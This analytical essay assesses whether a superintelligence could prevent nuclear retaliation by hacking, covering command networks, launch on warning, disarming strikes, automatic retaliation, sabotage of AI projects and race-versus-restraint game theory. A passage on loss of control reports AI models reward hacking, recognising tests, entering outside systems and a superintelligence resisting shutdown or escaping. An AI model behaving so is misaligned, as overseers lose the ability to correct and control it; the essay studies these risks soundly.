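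Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But a wider selection of wars would include clear failures. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan had much better technology than the guerrillas they fought, and both eventually withdrew.

The conquests fit Aschenbrenner's coup scenario better than his claim about hacking. A superintelligence that persuaded generals to change sides would be doing something like what Cortés did when he won local allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might need only better software, and he lists cyberwarfare alongside propaganda, drone control and missile defence. But he said in his talk that an AI takeover would realistically be mostly non-military. Winning allies also takes time. The Aztec capital fell two years after Cortés landed, and the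 Spaniards took about 40 years to fully control the Inca empire.

### From a gap of decades to a lead of months

Aschenbrenner links these cases to superintelligence by imagining the military progress of the 20th century squeezed into less than ten years. Armies would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles in a couple more, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. The comparison illustrates his forecast but isn't evidence for it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz is more cautious in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He agrees that an AI equivalent to 10,000 tireless Einsteins would produce many breakthroughs, but says that its effect on war is "a question of timeframe and use cases".

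The image allows a rough conversion between a lead in AI and a lead in weapons, since a century of progress in ten years is ten years of progress per year. A state would then need to be two to three years ahead in superintelligence to have the 20- to 30-year advantage that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. That agrees well with his claim about a lead of one to three years. A three-month lead, however, would be worth only two and a half years of ordinary military progress, even if factories could produce the new weapons at once. Few people would expect an army with 1991 equipment to crush one with 1988 equipment for that reason alone.

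Aschenbrenner could reply that a short lead works differently, because the leader would be ahead in intelligence rather than weapons and could use new software at once. The United States needed years to develop its stealth aircraft and train their pilots, so the Gulf War may understate how quickly a lead in software would matter.

It may also understate how quickly such a lead could disappear. Iraq could not have built stealth aircraft during the six weeks of bombing, even with a complete set of plans, but a rival that stole the leader's model weights would have the finished system.

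## Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Iraq could not hit an American city in 1991, so the coalition could safely leave hundreds of Iraqi tanks in working order, but an attacker that left ten Chinese nuclear missiles working might lose ten cities. A nuclear-armed rival is therefore the hardest test of the claim that superintelligence could win a war by hacking. Aschenbrenner's claim has to meet this test because his essays are mainly about a contest between the United States and China.

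### Why a few surviving weapons matter so much

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the idea that advanced AI would end nuclear deterrence. He cites Aschenbrenner as one of the idea's supporters. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive, but now the United States cannot safely invade it, despite having thousands more warheads. Fearon argues that this would still be true if AI made the American economy far larger.

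Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

An auction of this kind protects only what a state cares about intensely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes were too low for Americans to risk their own cities. They expect a state with much better AI to win more such wars. Hacking could therefore help the leading state win a regional war even if it disabled no enemy missiles, but it would not let that state dictate terms to China.

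### Three routes to a disarming strike

In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to prevent retaliation.

| Route | What the attacker must do | How AI might help | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the weapons | Find and hit every submarine, mobile launcher, silo and bomber at about the same time | Combine data from many sensors | Use decoys, netting, jamming and quieter submarines |
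| Block the launch order | Disable every path through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) | Find flaws in software | Keep backup networks, air gaps and sealed orders |
| Intercept the missiles | Shoot down everything that survives | Tell warheads from decoys and make interceptors cheaper | Add missiles and decoys, or deliver weapons another way |

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leading state would use sensors, drones and interceptors to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or shoot them down, but he assumes it would have a lead of a couple of years in which to build these systems. With a lead of only months, it would have to rely mostly on blocking the launch order.

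Destroying the weapons is difficult even with time to prepare. Seawater blocks radar, and background noise hides the faint sounds of a modern submarine so well that, according to Winter-Levy, submarines sometimes collide. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed one could fail. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the Cold War, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

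AI could change this over a decade or so. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the science would have advanced as far as it would in a century at today's pace. That would put it 50 years ahead of the level now expected by the time America's planned Columbia-class submarines retire. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, but it shows why a navy can't assume that a submarine designed to last for decades will stay hidden.

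### What hacking could do to nuclear command

The American NC3 network has more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani, including infrared satellites that spot missile launches, ground radars, command centres and communications stations. Some countries keep command bunkers as much as 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. AI would not make such bunkers easier to bomb, but it might make it easier to cut off their communications. For this reason, Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to damage nuclear command, though also the hardest to assess.

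Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear warheads rely on old and fairly simple technology and are not connected to a network, so hackers can't reach them directly. The systems that carry launch orders are a more likely target.

Winter-Levy thinks hackers could delay a launch order rather than prevent it for good. But a delay could be enough to defeat "launch on warning", the practice of firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation divides this practice into steps in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Sensors detect the attack and send the evidence to leaders, who work out what is happening and who is responsible. The leaders then send codes to the missile crews, who fire, and the missiles must get clear of their silos. If an attacker breaks any step or delays it for long enough, the missiles are still in their silos when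 the warheads arrive.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. One fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten minutes or less. Pimpale cites an estimate by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. A hack that blanked the warning screens for ten minutes could therefore leave a country too little time to launch its silo-based missiles before they were destroyed.

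Disabling a country's command network would not destroy a submarine at sea. The crew can retaliate an hour or a week later, unless the attacker uses the delay to find and sink the submarine. Fearon argues more generally that the effects of disabling a command network are temporary, so an attacker must also destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. That could involve destruction on the scale of Lieber and Press's 2006 plan for a strike on Russia, which needed 2,890 warheads for 799 targets.

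So an attempt to disarm Russia would probably start with hacking and go on to nuclear war. This gives hacking a much smaller role than Aschenbrenner's suggestion that it might shut down whole militaries. A state that only hacked Russia's command network would soon face an angry government that still had its missiles.

Winter-Levy sees three obstacles even to buying time. Nuclear command networks are probably among a state's best protected, and they use different software and several backup channels. Hackers would probably have to stay inside them for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. For the same reason, the hackers could not test their code on the real target, so they would have to build a copy of a secret network from whatever they knew about it.

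Recent progress in AI weakens some of these obstacles more than others. The Astra models took over the hardened British test network within hours, so a much better hacker might not need months of hidden access. But nobody was defending that network, and an intruder in a nuclear command network would have to learn how it worked without making a mistake that anyone noticed.

### Fearon's exchange of threats and responses

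To test the case against deterrence, Fearon imagines a debate in which an AI could quickly work out how to enter another country's NC3 network and disable or take control of it. Fearon replies that the country should air-gap the network thoroughly. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also thinks that thorough air-gapping could protect nuclear command from a disabling cyberattack.

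An air gap can't protect the whole chain, because leaders have to reach crews who are far away. Fearon accepts that large parts of the network must use electronic communication, and that submarines and some mobile launchers need radio or sound signals. He suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random and nobody uses one twice, no computer can predict the next one. This would stop an enemy from forging an order, but not from jamming the signal or breaking the transmitter.

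Fearon's imaginary opponent then suggests that the AI could get around the air gap by finding key people in the command network and brainwashing or blackmailing them, or by doing the same to the country's leaders. Fearon says he is not sure what anyone could do about that, and that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

This reply is less satisfying than the one about air gaps. It works against the idea of something close to mind control, but spies already bribe and blackmail people, and a superintelligence might be much better at it. A corrupted technician could carry malicious code into one building. To disable a whole arsenal, the attacker would need many such people at different sites, any of whom might report the approach. Submarine crews on patrol would be especially hard to persuade, since they have little outside contact.

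A rival's leaders could also have their own AI advisers. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively predicts that superhuman persuasion would work very well on an unaided person but much less well on someone with a trusted AI to check the arguments. A rival a few months behind in AI would probably have such advisers, although nobody knows how well they would counter persuasion by a more capable system.

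Fearon replies that even if AI made missile defence perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. If the AI could detect all the smugglers too, he says, "That would really be something." He calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go.

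He objects that someone who is free to assume any ability that physics allows can defeat any defence on paper. If such abilities were real, governments could do nothing useful except try to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own leaders with them.

This is a fair complaint about Aschenbrenner's "superhuman hacking scheme", which has no details a critic could check. But it doesn't show that no such scheme exists. Fearon sometimes gives defenders a similar benefit of the doubt, such as when he says he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make the radio links impenetrable. Both sides are guessing about systems whose designs are secret.

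### What even a superintelligence might not know

Fearon therefore looks for things a superintelligence could not do or would struggle to do. If a general chooses between several plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot know the result before the order goes out. In principle it could predict the toss from the exact movements of the coin, but it has no way to measure them. A commander could choose a missile launcher's next hiding place the same way.

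Complicated events are also hard to predict, even for a system that reasons perfectly, because they depend on facts it does not have. Fearon's examples include next week's lottery numbers and whether China and the United States will be at war in 2028. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of such facts, including whether a bomber had taken off early for training or a crew had repaired a faulty radio that morning.

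Fearon thinks it matters even more that nobody can rehearse the strike. An AI could learn to run a national air traffic system by trial and error, but it would get only one real attempt at disarming Russia, with no earlier attempts from which to estimate the odds. Its simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check. If it told the president that the plan had a 99% chance of working, the president would have no good way to tell whether it was right.

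Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, goes further in his book *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023). By Fearon's account, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no computer could do some of the necessary calculations. The hard part is combining readings from many sensors into one reliable picture of where every weapon is, and a defender can make this as hard as it likes by adding decoys. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing the book, reports its conclusion that total awareness of the battlefield is unreachable because sensors can't remove uncertainty. Lalwani cites Geist's further point that AI can help the hiding side by improving its deceptions.

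Winter-Levy does not go as far as Geist on the limits of computing. Caution is warranted because results about these limits usually concern exact answers to the hardest versions of a problem, while an attacker needs an answer only to the case it faces, which might be easier. For example, finding two noisy submarines near a known port would be easier than finding a dozen quiet ones among a thousand decoys.

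The limits apply less clearly to hacking than to finding submarines. Software does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so an attacker with an exact copy of a launch system could test an attack thousands of times. Secrecy and the difficulty of obtaining that copy protect the system better than any limit on computing does. Even with a copy, the attacker could not test its attack against backup systems it did not know existed.

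### Why 99% reliability may not be enough

To block a launch order, hackers would have to disable every system that could carry it, so they could easily fail even if they were very likely to disable each one. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 such systems, and hackers have a 99% chance of disabling each, independently of the others. Their chance of disabling all 100 would be only about 37% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

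| Independent systems | Chance of disabling each | Chance of disabling all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 150 | 99% | 22% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99% |

To be 99% sure of complete success, the hackers would need a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 against each individual system. Measuring a rate that low would take many thousands of realistic tests.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that the systems are independent, because military systems often share parts and therefore flaws. Suppose all 100 systems use the same chip, and an attack on a hidden flaw in it has a 90% chance of working. The attack would then disable either all the systems or none, so the attacker's chance of disabling all of them would rise from 37% to 90%. The average number disabled would fall from 99 to 90, but an attacker trying to prevent retaliation cares most about the chance that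 nothing survives.

A superintelligence might also find connections that the designers missed, such as two "separate" networks that depend on the same clock signal or power supply. But if even one of the 100 systems is a channel that doesn't use the chip and that hackers can't reach, such as an officer carrying written orders, the chance of complete success falls from 90% to zero.

The calculation is different for launch on warning, because every step has to work. Suppose there are five steps, each with four independent channels, and hackers disable any given channel 90% of the time. They would disable all four channels at a given step 66% of the time, but they need to do this at only one of the five steps, and their chance of that is over 99%. Hackers might therefore be quite likely to prevent a quick launch from silos but unlikely to prevent all retaliation, since a submarine captain who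 fires the next day does not need the warning radars.

### Why 95% success is not enough

The written summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026) says that even a strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave the stakes unchanged, because the remaining 5% could do terrible damage. According to Pimpale, the Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and 5% of those is 30. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts their accuracy at 55%. If the Chinese warheads arrived on 30 separate missiles without decoys, the interceptors would stop about 20 on average, and about ten would hit their targets.

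The drones Aschenbrenner describes would face the same difficulty. Delaney thinks tiny drones that block launch mechanisms with small explosions would be unlikely to stop every missile, and that dozens of warheads might remain for retaliation.

Winter-Levy describes a long debate over whether an attacker needs perfection. Most academics think relative numbers hardly matter once both sides can destroy some of each other's cities. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also think an enemy who expects the United States to limit the damage will take its threats more seriously.

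Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, said a leader might think quite differently about retaliation by five weapons than by 300. Some surely would, especially in a war that already seemed certain to go nuclear. In peacetime, though, a president would have to risk several cities to remove a danger that might never materialise. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when only the United States had nuclear weapons. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack, and they did not want to start another war.

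### How a large lead might endanger deterrence

Pimpale makes the most detailed opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026). He argues that nuclear forces are safe mainly because destroying them is too expensive. An attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept the surviving missiles, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks AI could make all of this affordable by the mid-2030s, without superintelligence or better robots.

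His argument depends on how much each side must spend to counter the other. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender of a city goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage would reverse. However, that would be a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts roughly a tenfold one for military hardware. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

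Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production, which includes materials and manual labour as well as engineering. He answers that many parts are expensive because of the design and testing behind them. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. This is a good reason to expect large savings on specialised parts, though not on steel or fuel.

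With cheaper hardware, a leading state could cover the oceans with radar satellites to search for the wakes of moving submarines and lasers that might detect a submarine 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so make leaders more willing to strike. In his longer study, he imagines an attack in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons.

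Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, or about 100,000 in the longer study, would shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calculates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18, because most would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough after a very successful first strike, but faster missiles would require many more interceptors.

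Pimpale gives hacking only a supporting role in a disarming strike. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but could exploit flaws found by AI to confuse the defenders, slow them down or make them doubt their screens. In his longer study, he writes that AI would help most directly with cyberattacks on command networks, but that their success is also the hardest to guarantee. He estimates that a state would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

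This supports Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of several years, but offers little support for the claim about a lead of months. Pimpale may underestimate how soon the software will be ready. He assumes that AI will not automate most programming until the 2030s, but it already wrote most of the code at one leading laboratory in 2026. Even with earlier software, a state would still have to launch 100,000 interceptors, and a rival would see the launches.

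### How long deterrence could buy time

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast the leader turns AI into a military advantage and how fast its rival adapts. If the leader is faster, the rival is vulnerable until it catches up. The rival would get some warning from new satellites and interceptors, but none from new software. A state that used AI to analyse intelligence it had already collected might learn where its rival's launchers were without anyone noticing. Hacking might also go unnoticed, and this lack of warning is the strongest reason to take a short lead seriously.

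He expects politics and bureaucracy to slow the leading state down even then. Officers would have to test the system and rewrite their plans, and a president would have to trust that it had correctly located every Chinese weapon. A few months may not be enough for that, although leaders who feared losing their advantage might hurry.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats deterrence as a way of buying time. A nuclear state can use the time to develop its own AI and improve its forces, but the time does not help a state that has no AI industry. The outcome therefore depends on the rival:

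- China would probably keep its deterrent. It has far fewer warheads than Russia, but its own AI industry could help it improve its forces and protect its leaders from manipulation, so the United States would remain too unsure of success to attack.
- Russia has a huge and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The United States might not need to disarm it. As other economies grew many times larger, Russia would have little influence left except its nuclear weapons, and it might eventually collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did.
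- Smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable, because they have fewer weapons to find or intercept and depend more on other countries. North Korea, for example, relies on China for food and coal.

If this is right, the hacking claim is weakest for China, the rival that most concerns Aschenbrenner. The forecast for Russia is the most speculative. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength and still can't make it do much against its will. Russia could presumably hold out at least as long. Fearon thinks North Korea's weapons make it quite secure against invasion, provided it can keep some of them safe from a first strike. Aschenbrenner doubts that it could.

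### Automatic retaliation and its dangers

A state that fears losing its command network can arrange to retaliate without it. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he or she opens the letter, which may contain an order to fire. Hackers who cut every link between London and a submarine would not prevent the commander from carrying out that order, and the silence might help convince him or her that Britain had been destroyed.

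The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for the same purpose. Sources disagree about how it works. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, by most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order. Pimpale thinks it gave the decision to people in a bunker. He adds that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but thought the risk of accidental war was too great.

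Goldstein and Salib expect more countries to consider such measures if AI threatens their arsenals. In the United States, only the president can order a launch, as far as the public knows, so assassinating the president could dangerously delay retaliation. The government could give more people that authority in advance. A country could also build a system that fired unless someone sent it a coded message at regular intervals. As a last resort, a state could hide a stockpile of weapons on its own territory and threaten to detonate it. Missile defences would be useless against that threat, and the state would hope that the effect on the world's climate would deter everyone.

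All of these measures make accidents more likely. If a system is set to launch when regular messages stop, a hacker who blocks them or a technician who breaks the transmitter could start a nuclear war. Extra launch authorities protect a country for the same reason that 100 independent systems are hard to silence, but each one could also launch by mistake. For example, if ten commanders each had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch over 30 years would be about 26%.

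Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms before. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, was about a minute from calling President Carter to report a Soviet attack when he learned that the warning was an error. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from a cloud for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. An automatic system might not have done so, and an adversary with superhuman hackers could cause false alarms deliberately or by accident.

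Horowitz argues that states will take fewer risks of this kind if they are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. A government that expected hackers to cut off its leaders within months would have a strong reason to abandon the principle, even if the hackers could not succeed.

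## How later writers used the claim to argue for racing, sabotage or restraint

If superintelligence could disarm a great power, by hacking or other means, governments would have to decide what to do before anyone built it. Aschenbrenner thought the United States should race and win. Later writers accepted much of his reasoning, but some expected China to sabotage the American project, and others thought both countries would be safer if neither built superintelligence.

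### Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards

Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to use part of a two-year lead for safety work and to offer China a deal once American victory is clear. He models this on the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. In Situational Awareness he calls this the only path shown to work. But it worked mainly on smaller states, and the Soviet Union, the most important rival, built its own bomb within a few years and kept it.

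He considers an earlier treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that military dominance was at stake, so each would want to cheat and expect the other to. He cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as a case where disarming during rapid technological change made matters worse.

The timing of Aschenbrenner's offer is a problem. He warns that rivals will want to disable the leader's AI data centres before it can build better weapons, and that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous". He hopes the deal will prevent such attacks. But China would have most reason to attack when it realised it was losing, which is also when he would make the offer. Its leaders would then have to trust a country close to complete dominance to keep its promise of non-interference. They could rely more on a promise made earlier, while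 they could still retaliate, but Aschenbrenner expects any agreement made that early to collapse.

### Who repeated the hacking claim

Many later writers cite Aschenbrenner for the idea of a decisive advantage without mentioning what he wrote about hacking. One exception is *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first state with superintelligence to overpower all others. The "extinction" camp expects humanity to lose control of it, and the "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without letting one state defeat the rest. The paper uses Aschenbrenner as one of its main sources for the dominance camp and quotes his words about "superhuman hacking".

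Amadori and colleagues also describe a stronger capability than Aschenbrenner did. Their survey's list of possible weapons includes cyberwarfare "potentially capable of completely disabling retaliatory capabilities", whereas Aschenbrenner forecast only that hacking could cripple "much of" a force. They leave out the words "cripple much of" when they quote him. They also drew on a RAND Corporation paper, so the stronger version may not come from him. They separately quote his sentence about a lead of months as evidence that nobody could catch up with the leader in AI, but stop before the part where he connects that lead to shutting down militaries.

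Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, uses Aschenbrenner's essays to discuss the race with China, the weak security of AI companies and the size of the American lead. He calls superintelligence "AGI". He thinks a lead of three to six months might be too short to offset China's gains, and that one or two years might be enough. But he also claims that the winner might gain an unprecedented military advantage immediately, in which case six months would be plenty.

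Zweibelson goes further than Aschenbrenner on the risk of war. He thinks a desperate rival might attack a country about to win the race with nuclear weapons, because that country might be vulnerable only until it could use its new system. He notes that Aschenbrenner's proposals do not consider a nuclear response.

Zweibelson's article treats cyberattacks as part of "phantasmal war", in which an AI destroys a society's shared sense of what is real. The AI might paralyse infrastructure, crash financial markets and flood social media with convincing fakes until soldiers no longer reported for duty. In one of his fictional scenarios, 80% of Taiwan's people suddenly lose the will to resist China. The scenario is not evidence that AI could do this. It targets people's will to resist, whereas Aschenbrenner's hackers attack the army's computers. Zweibelson's advice is still close to Aschenbrenner's.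 He recommends protecting AI secrets, restricting exports of advanced chips and keeping the democracies ahead.

### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that superintelligence might let one state dominate the rest, but they expect rivals to stop that state first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the Cold War's nuclear mutual assured destruction.

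"Superintelligence Strategy" expects less from hacking than Aschenbrenner does. It argues that an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure would give the attacker "subnuclear dominance", meaning great power over a rival whose nuclear deterrent still works. To gain a "strategic monopoly", a state would also have to overcome that deterrent.

Suppose the United States began a crash project to build superintelligence. If it lost control of the system, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If it kept control, China would be at its mercy. China would have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. If both governments understood this, neither would expect to finish such a project, so neither would try. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

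| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading researchers' messages through a flaw in Slack or the iPhone |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

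Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a company might mistake sabotage for bad luck. A government could bury its data centre to protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack the site before the builders finished.

In this strategy, the country that is behind does the hacking, and it attacks a data centre instead of an army. That is much easier, since ruining a single training run could set the leader back by months, but the leader would have better AI to defend itself with. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI favours attackers against critical infrastructure because its owners are slow to install fixes. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is harder to attack. A leading laboratory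 could update its own software that often, but the power plant supplying it might not.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose reply is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

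An intelligence explosion may not be easy to recognise. AI had sped up AI research gradually by late 2026, with no particular day on which a rival could have said the explosion had begun. If China attacked early, it would be bombing what looked like an ordinary technology company, but if it waited for proof, the new system might already be finished and copied to other data centres.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller considers how a country might deter attacks on its AI projects. Threats of punishment work poorly if the attacker can stay hidden. MAIM has the same problem, because a company that blames a sabotaged training run on bad luck doesn't learn that continuing is dangerous.

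Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could report whether a site followed the rules without revealing its secrets. A treaty against building superintelligence would need many of the same measures, yet they dismiss a moratorium on dangerous AI partly because nobody could verify it. If inspections can become good enough to make sabotage a stable threat, they might also become good enough to support such a treaty.

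### Why winning the race might be a disaster

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the most direct argument for such an agreement. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, and they argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous. They quote Aschenbrenner on "complete dominance" but not on hacking, so their argument would still apply if the advantage came from drones or missile defences.

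The first danger is war. An American project that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent would threaten China's survival, and China might attack the data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways this might be avoided and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might try to hide its project, but the enormous buildings and the amount of electricity it needed would make that hard. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. If China can steal the American system, the United States loses its lead, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack.

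A country that avoided war could still lose control of its own AI. Developers reward an AI for behaving as they want, but they cannot be sure what goal it has learned. It may find another way to earn the reward, or behave differently when nobody is testing it. Rendall and colleagues report that some models already knowingly break rules to earn rewards, and that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2026, AI models entered outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A superintelligence might harm people without hating them, because it wanted resources they need. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer achieve its goal.

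Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a state is to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that this would be both more harmful and more likely if the system gave the state a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could probably defeat its owner's too. Superintelligence would bring such an advantage only if it improved very quickly, because rivals could keep up with slow progress, and fast progress leaves little time to find out whether the system is safe. Developers would also have to teach the system to break into protected networks unnoticed, which adds to the danger because it would need the same skill to escape.

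Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% chance of losing control. That is about 33,000 times the limit they attribute to the physicist Arthur Compton before the first atomic test in 1945, when some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton thought a chance of more than three in a million would be too high.

If the country avoided war and kept control of the superintelligence, a few people would have enormous power over everyone else in it. The company, project leader or agency in charge could use the system at home as well as abroad, and Aschenbrenner himself describes how they might use it to stage a coup. A race would also encourage secrecy and haste, leaving Congress and the courts little time to set limits. Winning the race could therefore destroy American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

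If a country had an 80% chance of getting past each of these three dangers, it would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all of them.

### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

When Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty, he treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In the table, higher numbers are better and the American result comes first. The numbers for the trust dilemma follow Katzke and Futerman's description, and those for the prisoner's dilemma differ only in what a country gains by racing alone.

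| Choices | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only China races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Only the United States races | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the United States is sure that China will hold back, it should still race in the prisoner's dilemma, because racing is worth 12 and holding back is worth 10. In the trust dilemma it should hold back, because winning alone is worth only 2 after the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny. If it is sure that China will race, it should race in both games, because racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. So two countries in a trust dilemma can still end up racing if they are afraid enough of each other.

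If *p* is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value rises from 2 to 9, the threshold rises to 50%, and at 9.9 it is about 91%.

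Aschenbrenner's argument that cheating would be too tempting does not fully answer Katzke and Futerman. He says the cheater would gain a decisive advantage, but they already assume that and ask whether the advantage would be worth having. If a government values victory at 20, mutual restraint at 10 and disaster at 0, and its rival is holding back, cheating is the better choice only when the chance of getting past all three dangers is above 50%. An 80% chance of surviving each danger gives a 51% chance of surviving all three, which makes cheating barely worthwhile. With a 70% chance for each, the combined chance falls to 34%, and restraint is the better choice.

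His argument would be much stronger if the hacking claim were true, because a cheater that could win by hacking would have less reason to fear being attacked while it prepared. If hacking probably can't prevent nuclear retaliation, cheating is more dangerous than he suggests.

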